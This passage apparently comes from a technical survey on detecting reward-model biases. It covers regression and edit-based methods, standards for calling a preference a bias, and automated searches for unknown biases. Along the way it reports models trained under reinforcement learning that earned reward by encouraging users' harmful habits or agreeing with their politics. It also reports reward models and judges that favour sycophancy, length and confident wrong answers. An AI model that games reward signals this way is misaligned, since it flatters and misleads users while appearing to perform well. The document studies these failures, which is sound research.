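After centring, the lengths are −1, 0, 0 and 1, and the scores are −1, −1, 1 and 1. With length as the only feature, the average of length times score and the average of length squared are both 0.5. The coefficient is therefore 0.5/0.5 = 1, so each extra hundred words appears to raise the score by one point.

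Now add completeness, which is −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5 after centring. If a is the coefficient of completeness and b that of length, the formula for g amounts to two equations:

0.25a + 0.25b = 0.5
0.25a + 0.5b = 0.5

Subtracting the first from the second gives b = 0, so a = 2. The regression has recovered how the reward model works.

The coefficient of length fell from 1 to 0 although the reward model and the answers stayed the same. Different answers could also have changed it. If the incomplete answers had been 100 and 300 words long, and the complete ones had too, the coefficient would have been 0 even with length as the only feature. A reliance coefficient therefore depends on the reward model, the feature set and the data, so a claim about a reward model's reliance on length is incomplete unless it specifies the features and the data. Optimization can change how a policy writes, and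 therefore the data, so the coefficients may change even if the reward model doesn't.

### Omitted and badly measured features

The error in the first regression follows a general rule. When completeness is left out, the coefficient of length equals its coefficient with completeness included, plus the coefficient of completeness times the amount by which completeness rises per unit of length. Here that is 0 + 2 × 0.5 = 1. Leaving out a feature does not bias the other coefficients if it has no weight in the score or is uncorrelated with the features in the regression, but nobody can check either condition for a feature they haven't measured.

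Length is especially prone to this problem. *Patterning in Practice* cites figures from Singhal and colleagues (2024) showing that people chose the longer response 56% to 63% of the time in open preference datasets. Reward models trained on such data give scores that correlate strongly with length, but that correlation alone can't show whether the models reward information or padding.

Measuring completeness inaccurately leaves part of the error in place. If the dataset contains many answers like the four above and the annotator mislabels 10% of them at random, the regression gives completeness a coefficient of about 1.18 and length a coefficient of 0.53. The mislabeling restores more than half of the spurious effect because length helps predict which answers are really complete.

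Errors of this size are common. In HelpSteer2, the reliability of a single annotator's ratings, based on agreement with other annotators, was 0.62 for helpfulness, 0.31 for complexity and 0.26 for coherence, where 1 is perfect. Length, by contrast, can be measured exactly, so a regression that controls for quality with a single human rating is likely to attribute some of quality's effect to length.

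### Features that move together

If the dataset contained only answers A and C, every complete answer would be a hundred words longer than the incomplete one. Two points for completeness, two points per hundred words, or one point for completeness plus one per hundred words would all fit the scores exactly. The matrix E[ΦΦᵀ] then has no inverse, so the formula gives no answer.

Real features are rarely perfectly collinear, but strong correlations still make the coefficient estimates unstable. If two features have correlation ρ, the standard error of each coefficient is 1/√(1 − ρ²) times what it would be without the correlation. In the example with four answers, ρ is 0.71 and the standard error grows by 41%. At a correlation of 0.95, the standard error more than triples, and a small change in the data can move most of the credit from one feature to the other.

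Ridge regression, which penalises large weights, makes the estimates more stable. With only answers A and C, and a light penalty, it would give about one point to completeness and one point to length. But this even split comes from the penalty, and other splits would fit the data equally well. Reporting one result for a group of related features is often more sensible, as is finding responses in which the features vary independently. Some features can't be fully separated. *Reward Bias Substitution* gives the example of exclamation marks, whose number is limited by the length of the response. Counting them per hundred words weakens that link.

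### Controls that remove part of the effect

Controlling for every available feature can remove part of the effect that the investigator wants to measure. Suppose a writer adds a hundred words to answer A to cover the missing benefits, and its score rises by two points. The regression that controls for completeness still gives length a coefficient of zero, because it compares answers that are equally complete.

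Both results are correct. Controlling for completeness is appropriate for testing whether padding raises the score, but not for measuring what happens when writers expand their answers in the usual way, because expanding an answer usually adds information. *Reward Bias Substitution* describes length as affecting the score through several such features, including comprehensiveness, hedging and sycophancy.

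Human ratings of overall quality are a particularly risky control because they depend on many of the same features as the score. If the regression includes these ratings, the coefficient of clarity, for example, measures only the reward model's preference for clarity beyond the human preference. That coefficient helps identify where a reward model departs from human judgment, but it is not the total effect of clarity on the score.

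Even with the right controls, a reliance coefficient can differ from the edit effect. In an earlier example, bullets added a point to responses covering separate items and subtracted half a point from connected arguments. The edit effect was 0.27, but a regression on bullets and content type gives bullets a coefficient of 0.61. The regression gives the most weight to the content type in which bulleted and plain responses are both common, and only 4 of the 49 connected arguments had bullets. Adding an interaction between bullets and content type would recover the separate effects of 1 and −0.5, but the investigator would first have to suspect that they differ.

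### From human choices to reward scores

The early regressions in this area studied preference data. When the data consist of choices instead of scores, the investigator can use the Bradley–Terry formula with a weighted sum of features in place of the score:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = σ(g · (φ(y₁) − φ(y₂))),

where φ(y) lists the features of response y. Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, fitted a model of this kind to human choices between responses, with features that a language model had labelled. People were more likely to prefer a response that matched the user's views. Junlong Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Human and LLM Preferences*, compared people with 32 language models. People cared less about errors and disliked responses that admitted limits, while advanced models gave more weight to correctness.

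*SEAL* (Revel and colleagues, 2025) applied the method to reward models by regressing their scores on two groups of features, those the developers wanted to reward and those they didn't. A regression on scores can show whether a reward model learned the patterns that regressions on choices find in its training data.

Coefficients from one preference dataset may not hold in another. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites Findeis and colleagues (2025), who found that the rule "prefer neutrality over information" predicted 58.0% of the relevant human choices in PRISM, a dataset of conversations with users from many countries. On data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare models, the same rule predicted only 40.8%, so people there chose against the rule more often than they followed it.

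### Eighty-four features and 25 reward models

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) ran a much larger regression in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, using 57,900 preference pairs from PRISM and 137,000 from Community Alignment, a dataset in which one language model wrote all the responses. They used software tools, small classifiers and GPT-4.1-nano to measure 84 features of each response. These included its length, 28 emotions, and behaviours such as refusing a request or adding a disclaimer. The regression also included information supplied with the datasets, such as facts about the user and, for PRISM, which of 21 language models had written each response.

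For each dataset, the researchers trained 25 reward models from the same one-billion-parameter language model. They varied which users' data they left out, so that every pair was in the training data of 20 reward models but not the other five. They could then ask which features predict a reward model's behaviour on the pairs it was trained on and on new pairs.

The regression uses the differences in features between the chosen and rejected responses to predict the probability that the reward models assign to the user's choice, rather than the score itself. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this probability rises as the chosen response's score increases relative to the rejected one's. If this probability is higher when the chosen response is the longer one, the reward models tend to favour length.

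Verhoeven and colleagues fitted a small neural network, which can capture curved relationships but has no simple coefficients to interpret. They therefore used Shapley values, which divide each prediction among the features. A feature's share is the change in the prediction when that feature is added to the calculation, averaged over every possible order of adding the features one at a time.

In the example with four answers, the score depends only on completeness, but length still helps predict the score when completeness is unknown. The Shapley calculation gives length credit for this when length comes first. Averaged over both orders and all four answers, the size of length's contribution is 0.25 points, compared with 0.75 for completeness. Under this rule, a feature can therefore have a clearly nonzero Shapley value even if its reliance coefficient is zero.

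On PRISM, the full set of features explained 56% of the variation (R²) for pairs the reward models had seen and 52% for pairs they hadn't. On Community Alignment, it explained 63% and 38%. The table shows five groups of features on PRISM. A larger Shapley value means a larger average contribution to the predictions, and the last two columns show how much each group explained alone.

| Group of features | Shapley value, seen pairs | Shapley value, unseen pairs | R² alone, seen pairs | R² alone, unseen pairs |
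|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which model wrote the response | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.27 | 0.12 |
| Strength of the user's preference | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.36 | 0.30 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Behaviours such as refusing | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Sycophancy | 0.02 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |

The identity of the model that wrote the response was the strongest predictor by Shapley value. The reward models weren't given this identity, so they must have responded to differences in style or quality. They ranked the 21 models much as the users did, with a rank correlation of at least 0.81. They often misranked pairs that weren't in their training data when the user had preferred the response from the usually less popular model.

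The effect of model identity does not show that the reward models are biased towards particular companies' models. Model identity stands in for everything that distinguishes one model's writing from another's, including accuracy and other good qualities that the 84 features may have missed. Its estimated effect can also include the effects of features that are in the regression. If one model writes longer answers and scores well because of it, the regression can attribute the higher scores to either length or identity.

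The ranking also depends on the measure, so any claim that one feature "matters most" needs to include the measure used. By itself, the strength of the user's preference explained more than model identity did, for both seen and unseen pairs. The loss for PRISM encouraged larger score gaps when the user's preference was stronger, which may partly account for the importance of preference strength on seen pairs. Length and complexity explained nothing by themselves, despite a large Shapley value on unseen pairs. Their effect may appear only once the regression accounts for which model wrote the response, for example because some popular models wrote shorter answers.

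On pairs they had not trained on, the reward models did better when the chosen response was longer or more complex, and worse when it was shorter. The effect was weaker on pairs they had trained on. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models learned to favour length in general and memorised the exceptions. The experiment may exaggerate the memorisation, because the researchers deliberately trained the models for three passes through the data, although performance on new pairs was best after one. Repeating the PRISM analysis with a three-billion-parameter model gave almost the same ranking of feature groups, though both models are small by current standards.

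Community Alignment gives a clear example of an omitted feature. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. The researchers found no difference in these users' English or in the topics they discussed, but nearly all of them, unlike other users, had joined in a second round of recruitment. Something about that round may explain the result, in which case the coefficient for education would be misleading.

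### How much of the score human ratings explain

Besides coefficients, a regression shows how much of the variation in scores the measured features explain together. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski calculated this for six reward models, using HelpSteer2's five human ratings (helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity) as the features. The ratings generally explained more of the variance in scores among answers to the same prompt (31% to 42%) than between different prompts (6% to 33%).

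On the older HelpSteer dataset, the ratings explained 23% of the within-prompt variance for one Skywork reward model and 46% for ArmoRM. ArmoRM's developers trained it on HelpSteer ratings, which probably accounts for some of this difference. Length alone explained at most 12% of the within-prompt variance for any of the six models, and almost none for two of them.

The unexplained part isn't necessarily bias. Some of it reflects errors in the human ratings, which limit how well any regression can do, and some may reflect nonlinear effects or aspects of quality that five numbers don't capture. A small share for length doesn't show that the reward model's preference for length is weak, because the share also depends on how much the responses vary in length. Suppose a reward model adds one point for a list. This adds 0.25 to the variance of the scores if half the responses are lists, but only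 about 0.02 if 2% are. A policy could exploit the preference in either case.

### One judge, three sets of coefficients

In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used regression to find out what an AI judge had rewarded during training. They trained 11 language models in three simulated settings: a therapy chatbot, a general chatbot that people ask about taking up harmful habits, and a chatbot that discusses politics. The judge, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, predicted how satisfied each user would be. The regression covers 15,636 responses to the simulated users who wanted encouragement for a bad idea or agreement with their politics.

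A second judge rated how far each response went along with the user in this way. Eshuijs and colleagues regressed the reward on this harm rating, then added nine text features, such as length, number of questions and frequency of cautious phrases.

| Setting | Variance explained by the harm rating | With nine text features added |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful habits | 29% | 48% |
| Therapy | 5% | 24% |
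| Politics | 65% | 70% |

In the therapy and harmful-habits settings, a model could earn reward by asking the user questions, without encouraging anything harmful. Cautious phrases lowered the reward in all three settings. The regression controls for the harm rating, so the coefficient for caution leaves out any reward that a cautious response lost by being less encouraging. The coefficient therefore probably understates caution's total effect.

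Several coefficients changed sign between settings. Words such as "however" were associated with lower rewards in the two advice settings and higher rewards in the political one. The researchers had expected lower rewards in the political setting too, since these users wanted agreement. But when they read the responses, they found that many mentioned the opposing view first and then explained why the user was right, so a feature meant to measure balance often reflected agreement. Using lists or headings was also associated with lower rewards for advice on harmful habits and slightly higher rewards for politics. A regression that pooled all three settings would have averaged these opposite effects.

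Collinearity makes the coefficients on the two measures of questions hard to interpret. In the harmful-habits setting, only questions beginning with words like "what" and "how" had a significant coefficient, while in the therapy setting, only the total number of questions did. The judge may have treated the two kinds of questions differently, or, because the measures overlap, the regression may have attributed most of their shared effect to one measure in each setting.

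The models wrote fewer harmful responses in the therapy setting, which left the regression less variation to work with, so the 5% there doesn't show that harm had no effect on the judge's scores. Eshuijs and colleagues make this point, and say that their coefficients describe what the judge rewarded among the responses the models wrote. They also chose the text features after looking at the responses whose reward differed most from what the harm rating would suggest. This is a sensible way to find candidate features, but a test on new responses would better show how much they explain.

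### When to use regression and when to edit

Regression is the better choice when there are many features. Testing Verhoeven and colleagues' 84 features by editing would take 84 sets of rewrites, each with its own instructions and checks. Their regression needed only one set of responses and a way to measure each feature. Regression can also include features found by a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into simpler parts without anyone having to name them first.

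Natural responses also contain no traces of a rewriter. They show which features occur together, and this can help predict what a policy will learn. They can also be used to study features that are impossible to edit in isolation, such as which model wrote a response.

Editing is better than regression for establishing that a particular feature changes the score, and it is the only option when the feature hardly ever appears in the data. It works well to pick out candidates with a regression and then test the most important ones with edited pairs. The second step is useful because a strong predictor can have almost no effect when edited, as length did in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. Chance also produces false candidates. If none of 84 features had any effect, about four would still pass the usual 5% significance test.

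Regression can also help adjust for unintended changes in edited pairs. An investigator can measure the other features of both versions and regress the change in score on all the changes at once. If a rewriter lengthens some responses while turning them into lists, this separates the effect of the list from that of the extra words. It can't separate the effect of a list from that of a bold heading if the rewriter adds a heading to every list, because the two changes are then perfectly collinear.

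## When a score-moving feature is a bias and when it is a sign of quality

An edited pair or a regression can show that a feature goes with a higher score. That alone does not make the preference a bias, since accuracy raises scores too. Calling it a bias takes an argument with two premises:

1. The feature moves the score.
2. A stated standard does not favour the feature, or favours it less strongly than the score does.

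A reward model's preference for a feature is a bias relative to a standard of quality if that standard does not justify it. The methods described so far test whether the feature changes the score. To judge whether the change is justified, investigators have used human verdicts on the same pairs, the verdicts of a stronger AI judge, known correct answers and written rules. These standards can disagree about the same feature, so a claim of bias is incomplete without a stated standard.

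### Human verdicts on the same pairs

Bharadwaj and colleagues applied the human standard to five features: length, structure (such as list formatting), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. For each feature, they used RATE to make two responses to each of 100 questions, one with more of the feature and one with less. The sycophancy questions expressed an opinion that a response could agree with, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" Three people judged each pair by majority vote. Four reward models and three AI judges then compared the same responses.

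The study uses two measures:

skew = (1/N) Σ 1[Δsᵢ > 0]

miscalibration = (1/N) Σ |1[Δsᵢ > 0] − hᵢ|

Here Δsᵢ is the score of the version with more of the feature minus the score of the other version, and 1[…] equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. The human verdict hᵢ is 1 if the majority preferred the version with more of the feature. Skew is how often the model gives that version the higher score, and miscalibration is how often the model's ranking differs from the majority's.

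Overall, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of comparisons, but the reward models' rate ranged from about 15% for structure to over 50% for vagueness and jargon. The last column of the table gives the share of decided pairs on which all three people agreed, derived from the paper's agreement rates.

| Feature | Reward models preferred it | People preferred it | Unanimous human verdicts |
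|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | 89.5% | about as often | 42% |
| Vagueness | about 61% | much less often | 57% |
| Length | 60.1% | 33.7% | 16% |
| Jargon | 47.5% | 20.9% | 32% |
| Sycophancy | slightly less often than people | about 50% | 22% |

Whether the reward models are biased toward jargon depends on the standard used to judge them. They scored the response with jargon higher in about half of the pairs, while people preferred it in only a fifth. If human preference is the standard, the models favored jargon more than twice as often as they should, but a test that used an even split as the standard would find no bias.

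Miscalibration is a poor measure of bias by itself, because it also counts disagreements unrelated to a consistent preference. The gap in skew for jargon is 26.6 points, so a bias towards jargon could account for that much disagreement, but the actual disagreement was over 50%. This is only possible if the reward models also rejected the jargon in more than half of the pairs where people preferred it. The low miscalibration for structure makes the reward models look better than it should, because two judges who each picked the structured response 89.5% of the time, regardless of content, would disagree on only 19% of pairs.

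Bharadwaj and colleagues also correlated the change in each feature with the verdicts on the edited pairs. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people, indicating mild dislike, and +0.36 for a reward model, indicating a moderate preference for the features. Despite the negative average, people liked one of the features, structure.

Human verdicts can also be noisy. The three annotators agreed unanimously on only 16% of the length pairs and 22% of the sycophancy pairs, while three people tossing coins would agree on 25%. The annotators could also declare a tie, which makes unanimity rarer, but their individual verdicts on these two features are clearly weak evidence. This noise inflates apparent miscalibration. If each annotator has a 60% chance of picking the response that most people would prefer, the majority of three picks it 65% of the time, and a reward model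 that always matched the wider public would still appear miscalibrated on 35% of pairs.

Who the judges are and what they compare also matter. Judging vagueness required technical knowledge, so three of the researchers judged those pairs themselves. They had already described a preference for vague answers to scientific questions as a clear flaw, so their verdicts may well be right but are not independent of the hypothesis. In the reward models' training data, when only one response contained jargon, labellers chose it 54.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% in the edited pairs. Jargon often comes with expertise in natural responses, and people noticed when the rewriter added jargon without the expertise.

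A deeper objection is that people share some of the biases. *Reward Bias Substitution* collects evidence that annotators systematically reward both length and sycophancy. A reward model that rewards flattery exactly as much as people do passes the human test, though many developers would still not want to train on it. When Bharadwaj and colleagues retrained their reward models to score sycophantic responses lower, disagreement with people rose from 40.6% to 44.4%. The change is small enough to be chance, but if it is real, the models got worse by the human standard even though anyone who thinks flattery harms users would consider them improved.

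### A stronger AI judge

Human judgments are slow and expensive to collect, so some researchers use a stronger AI judge instead, as Wang and colleagues do in their automated search for unknown biases. But the judge may have the same bias as the reward model, or a worse one. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, the AI judges (GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) preferred the sycophantic response in roughly 75% to 85% of pairs, while people preferred it in about half. If those judges were the standard, a reward model that chose the sycophantic response 70% of the time would not appear biased toward sycophancy, even though it chose that response more often than people did.

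Judges can also rely on a feature that usually accompanies quality but does not guarantee it. *When Vision-Language Models Judge Without Seeing* (2026) tested judges that assess answers about images, and found that they favoured informative answers over correct ones. In the original data, the more informative answer was the wrong choice in 32% of pairs, so favouring it usually worked, and the judges were right more than 65% of the time. Raising that share to 50% reduced accuracy to slightly above guessing, because the judges had been relying on informativeness.

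Disagreement with a judge is therefore more informative than agreement. If a capable judge penalizes a feature that the reward model favors, one of them is wrong and the feature is worth investigating. If they agree, they may both be right, or they may have learned the same bias from similar training data. Newer judges may be less prone to these errors, but checking this requires one of the other standards.

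### Known correct answers

Using questions with known answers avoids relying on either human preferences or the judge's. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five reward models this way, including the one then ranked first on RewardBench 2.

For length, they had a small language model solve grade-school maths problems many times. For each problem, they picked one correct solution (171 words on average) and one wrong solution (184 words), then had the model expand the correct one to an average of 477 words. They considered a reward model unbiased if it preferred the correct solution to the wrong one equally often whether the correct one was short or long. All five reward models failed this test, in different directions. An older model based on DeBERTa did better when the correct solution was long. Several newer models did worse when it was long, and sometimes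 chose a short wrong solution over a long correct one. The developers of these newer models had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

Most people would rather read 171 words than 477 about a simple sum, and the standard allows a reward model to share that preference. The problem is that length sometimes determined whether a right or a wrong solution scored higher. Some of the long solutions may also contain errors introduced when they were expanded, which would justify a lower score.

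The sycophancy test used only questions for which the reward model already gave the correct option the highest score. This filter matters because deferring to the user is reasonable when one doesn't know the answer. Fein and colleagues then added a suggested answer to the user's message. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still favored it in 24% to 63% of cases. One model, from the Allen Institute for AI, favored 99.6% of correct suggestions and 58% of wrong ones, so the same tendency produced both its best result and one of its worst.

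This suggests that the reward model itself uses agreement partly as a sign of quality, and a further experiment supports this. Fein and colleagues compared a reward model's internal activity on examples with and without a feature, used the average difference as the direction representing that feature, and removed that component before the model computed its score. For length and hedging, this reduced the bias and left accuracy on RewardBench 2 almost unchanged. For sycophancy, they could not reduce agreement with wrong suggestions without also losing agreement with correct ones or introducing some other drawback.

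Fein and colleagues acknowledge that correct answers are available only for some tasks. Those answers settle only questions about correctness, and can't establish whether an essay should have headings, for example. They also report that reward scores correlate with how typical a response is of particular language models' writing, at about 0.1 on average and 0.2 to 0.4 for some models. They treat this as a bias, but that test has no correct answers to check against. If one model's typical phrasing is also clearer, part of the correlation reflects quality.

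### A written rule

An investigator can also write down in advance how scores ought to behave. For hedging, Fein and colleagues propose the ranking

r(C) ≥ r(C+U) ≥ r(I+U) ≥ r(I),

where C is a correct answer, I an incorrect one, and U an added expression of uncertainty such as "I'm not entirely sure, but I think". A confident correct answer should score highest and a confident wrong answer lowest. The advantage of a rule like this is that critics can point to the inequality they reject.

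The weakness is that someone has to choose the rule, and careful researchers choose differently. As described earlier, one group counts assertive wording as irrelevant to quality, while another holds that deleting a hedge should change the verdict.

Surveying people about their values does not settle how much length should count. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, compared what 1,396 participants in PRISM said they valued with the ratings they gave to 29,347 responses. How participants ranked seven attributes, such as factuality and helpfulness, did not detectably predict how much weight their ratings gave to length. Their explicit requests for shorter or longer answers did predict it, even when they had made those requests in earlier conversations. A rule such as "reward factual and helpful answers" therefore has to mention length to be usable as a standard.

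### Theories of spurious features

Classifier researchers looked for a general definition of a spurious feature, meaning a feature that a model should not rely on. If such a definition worked, it could remove the need to choose a standard.

In *Competency Problems*, Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) propose a criterion that requires only the data: no single feature in a language-understanding task should carry information about the label. If two labels are equally common, a review containing "amazing" should be positive with probability 0.5, because the word can also appear in a negated or sarcastic sentence. They treat any departure from this as an artifact of how people gathered the examples. In their model, a collector who sees the word in a negative review discards the example with probability r and draws another, which raises the share of positive reviews among those with the word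 from 1/2 to 1/(2 − r).

Labellers chose the formatted response in 65.5% of cases, which would correspond to an r of 0.47. Gathering more data in the same way doesn't remove the artifact, and makes it easier to detect. But a feature that wins 51% of 100,000 pairs is already more than six standard errors from an even split, so in a large preference dataset almost every feature would count as spurious, including those that people value for good reason. Gardner and colleagues want to test whether a machine understands language, and grant that using the word "amazing" helps if the goal is only to classify real reviews. A reward model's task is closer to classifying real reviews.

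*Informativeness and Invariance* (Eisenstein, 2022) shows why correlations alone can't distinguish a bias from a sign of quality. If a group of reviewers likes pizza, both "pizza" and "amazing" will correlate with positive reviews. Changing "the pizza was amazing" to "the movie was amazing" preserves the sentiment, but changing it to "the pizza was greasy" reverses it. Conversely, in a dataset with the right balance of negated and plain sentences, neither "not" nor "delicious" would correlate with the label, although changing either one would reverse the sentiment. Eisenstein concludes that any meaningful definition of spuriousness requires knowledge of the task.

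Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, define the property that an invariance test checks. Let X(z) be the text as it would have been if some factor Z had taken the value z. Counterfactual invariance to Z requires a predictor f to give every such version of the text the same output:

f(X(z)) = f(X(z′)) for all values z and z′.

For a reward model, this amounts to an edit effect of zero on every response, which is stricter than a zero average.

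Requiring invariance to Z makes sense only if Z should not matter, which can't be determined from the definition. In one of the paper's examples, a model uses the text of a product review to predict how many "helpful" votes it will get. An enthusiastic reviewer may write a longer and more detailed review, which really is more helpful. Enthusiasm may also correlate with "helpful" votes for an unrelated reason, for instance if people who buy books write more upbeat reviews and also click "helpful" more often. A predictor that is invariant to enthusiasm has to ignore both connections, including the extra detail that enthusiasm brings. Veitch and colleagues say the analyst must judge whether each connection is spurious.

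Some features should matter, but only in combination with others. Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, separate these with two probabilities:

- The probability of necessity is the chance that a text with the feature and the label would lose the label if the feature were changed.
- The probability of sufficiency is the chance that a text with neither would gain the label if the feature were added.

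A director's name in a film review has low necessity and low sufficiency for the review's sentiment, so a model should ignore it. In contradiction detection, removing "not" from a sentence that contradicts another usually ends the contradiction, but adding "not" to an arbitrary sentence often doesn't create one. A good model's verdict *should* change when someone deletes "not", so an invariance test, which requires the verdict to stay the same, would wrongly fail that model. Evaluators should instead check whether a model predicts a contradiction from "not" alone.

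That is harder to test, because the investigator has to keep the feature, change its surroundings so that the right answer changes, and check whether the model's answer changes too. The new surroundings also introduce other difficulties. One model that Joshi and colleagues tested was right on 56.2% of the HANS pairs where word overlap suggests the wrong answer, but on 93.6% of comparable pairs from MultiNLI, its ordinary training task. How much it appeared to rely on overlap therefore depended heavily on the test.

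All of these theories still require a standard, but they help identify what people must decide when setting one, as three disputed features show.

### Lists in how-to guides

Removing the step numbers from a good how-to guide can make it hard to follow, but adding numbers to wrong instructions doesn't make them right. A reward model should therefore score a good guide higher with numbers than without, and should still prefer a correct guide without numbers to a wrong one with them. Preferring the wrong guide is evidence of bias. Passing an invariance test on these prompts, by scoring a good guide the same with and without numbers, would also be a fault because the numbers make the guide better.

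Votes by real users also suggest that the value of formatting depends on the task. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) analysed 137,293 votes on Compar:IA, a French government website where people compare answers from two anonymous models. In requests for an explanation, a response with one standard deviation more list items than its rival had 14.4% higher odds of winning. In writing tasks, the odds were only 3.8% higher, and the difference could have been due to chance. Code blocks were associated with 13.1% higher odds in programming tasks and 6.1% lower odds in writing tasks, but showed no clear association when the researchers pooled all tasks. The researchers sorted the tasks by keyword without validating the results, so the exact figures are tentative.

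An average over prompts can hide two opposite biases. Suppose people prefer the list version in 90% of how-to pairs and 30% of essay pairs, and a reward model scores it higher in 60% of both. With equal numbers of each, the overall rates match, but the model undervalues lists in how-to responses and overvalues them in essays. Skywork-V2-8B scored lists higher on how-to prompts but not on varied ones, which may have been appropriate. Checking this would require human judgments on the how-to pairs.

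### Length that carries content

*Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations* (2024) divides response quality into desirability and information mass. Desirability covers things like consistency and lack of toxicity, and doesn't depend on length. Information mass is the amount of information in the response, and longer responses usually contain more. A preference for length may therefore be a preference for information, which is a merit by most standards.

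The human evidence fits this distinction. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had a rewriter lengthen responses and change nothing else, people preferred the longer version only a third of the time. But length looks like an advantage in the natural responses in PRISM, which people rated from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues found that an answer one standard deviation longer than others to the same prompt scored 5.56 points higher, after they adjusted for 11 other features and for which model wrote it. No other feature they measured had a stronger association with the ratings.

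Extra length also seems to help less when answers are already long. The median response was 57 words in PRISM and 691 tokens in Compar:IA. Among the shorter Compar:IA answers, an extra standard deviation of length went with 44.6% higher odds of winning, compared with 6.3% among the longer ones. A reward model that gave the same bonus for every hundred words could be roughly right about short answers but biased about long ones.

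Many leaderboards and some training methods control for length. PRISM participants perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so controlling for length also removes part of what they perceived as factuality. The study did not independently check accuracy, so the longer answers may have been more factual or may only have seemed so.

Zilinskas and colleagues ranked 116 models by the French votes, then again after adjusting for formatting, length and language, which moved 36 of them by ten places or more. If presentation only distorted the votes, the adjusted ranking should agree better with tests of capability. For the 38 models also in the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, the rank correlation fell from 0.717 to 0.635. The correlation fell on six of the seven measures they used. The differences could be due to chance, and such benchmarks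 don't measure whether an answer is pleasant to read. The results are therefore weak evidence that the adjustment removed some quality, and they don't support treating the adjusted ranking as more accurate.

A result that looks right does not validate an adjustment. On the website's live leaderboard, switching on the control for length and formatting moved GPT-5.3 from 47th place to first and Mistral Medium from second to 28th. Zilinskas and colleagues point out that this is reassuring only to someone who already expected that order.

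The same kind of correction has measurably worsened reward models. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites a study by Bu and colleagues (2025) of two methods that weaken the correlation between reward and length. Both lowered overall accuracy and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where annotators favoured the longer response. A better correction would penalise padding but still reward added information, which requires testing the two with separate edits.

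### Hedging that is accurate

Reward models and judges tend to penalize expressions of uncertainty whether or not they are warranted. All five reward models that Fein and colleagues tested scored a confident wrong answer above the same answer with a hedge, contrary to the researchers' rule. Adding a hedge to the correct answer lowered accuracy by 22.6% on average. *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) found a similar effect in an AI judge, Llama-3-70B. The judge chose a stronger model's answers over a weaker model's in 58.6% of comparisons, but in only 22.8% after the researchers added expressions of uncertainty to the stronger model's answers.

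People seem to penalize hedging less severely. In the PRISM ratings, words of caution made almost no difference to the score, although refusals and disclaimers lowered it by about two points per standard deviation. A strong penalty for hedging is therefore probably a bias by the human standard, but people also give little reward for admitting doubt. Someone who wants a model to express uncertainty honestly needs to use the correct-answer standard or a rule instead.

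Fein and colleagues' ranking goes some way towards this, but it leaves out the sizes of the gaps. Suppose a policy is right with probability q. Hedging costs it r(C) − r(C+U) when it is right and gains it r(I+U) − r(I) when it is wrong, so hedging raises the expected score if

(1 − q)[r(I+U) − r(I)] > q[r(C) − r(C+U)].

Suppose hedging lowers a right answer's score by one point and raises a wrong answer's score by one point. Hedging then increases the policy's expected reward when the policy is less than 50% likely to be right. If hedging instead raises a wrong answer's score by three points, the threshold is 75%. Both reward models prefer the confident version of a right answer and the hedged version of a wrong one, but they would teach quite different habits. If a reward model prefers the confident version of both right and wrong answers, hedging never increases the expected reward.

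The ranking also assumes that the hedge is separate from the answer. This assumption holds for "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is 12", where the hedge describes only the writer's confidence. It fails for the scientific claims discussed earlier, which become wrong answers if "may" is removed.

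## Automated search for unknown biases

An investigator must think of a feature before editing it, measuring it or asking people about it. Few people would think to check whether a reward model prefers responses with three spaces between the words. Wang and colleagues found that Skywork-V2-8B often prefers them, although it led the RewardBench 2 rankings at the time. They had a language model propose features, tested each feature with edited pairs, and then had a language model write variations on the most promising ones.

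### From sampled responses to a list of biases

The search measures each feature A in two ways. R(A) is the edit effect on the reward model's score. J(A) is the share of edited pairs in which an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, prefers the version with the feature. Wang and colleagues call A a bias if R(A) > 0 and J(A) < 0.5, so they treat the judge's preferences as the standard.

They ran the search separately on 20 topics, such as medical advice and requests to confirm a conspiracy theory, because a reward model may favour a feature on some topics only. The steps for one topic are:

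1. A language model invents situations that fit the topic, and another writes several user prompts for each.
2. Six open language models, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, answer the prompts, and the reward model scores the answers.
3. A language model reads several answers to one prompt, sorted by score, and proposes features that are more common among the high-scoring ones.
4. A language model groups proposals with similar meanings and keeps one from each group, which leaves 64 candidates.
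5. A rewriter adds each candidate feature to answers from a batch of 16 or 32 prompts, which gives estimates of R(A) and J(A).
6. The search keeps the 16 candidates with the best combinations of high R(A) and low J(A).
7. A language model writes four variations of each survivor. Survivors and variations then go through the measurement and selection again, for five rounds in total.
8. The last ten candidates face new prompts, with three rewriters instead of one.

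The researchers reverse the scores when they ask the language model for proposals, so that the high-scoring answers appear to be the bad ones. This steers the language model towards features that people may dislike. They also don't mention reward model biases in the instructions, because the language model might otherwise repeat the well-known ones.

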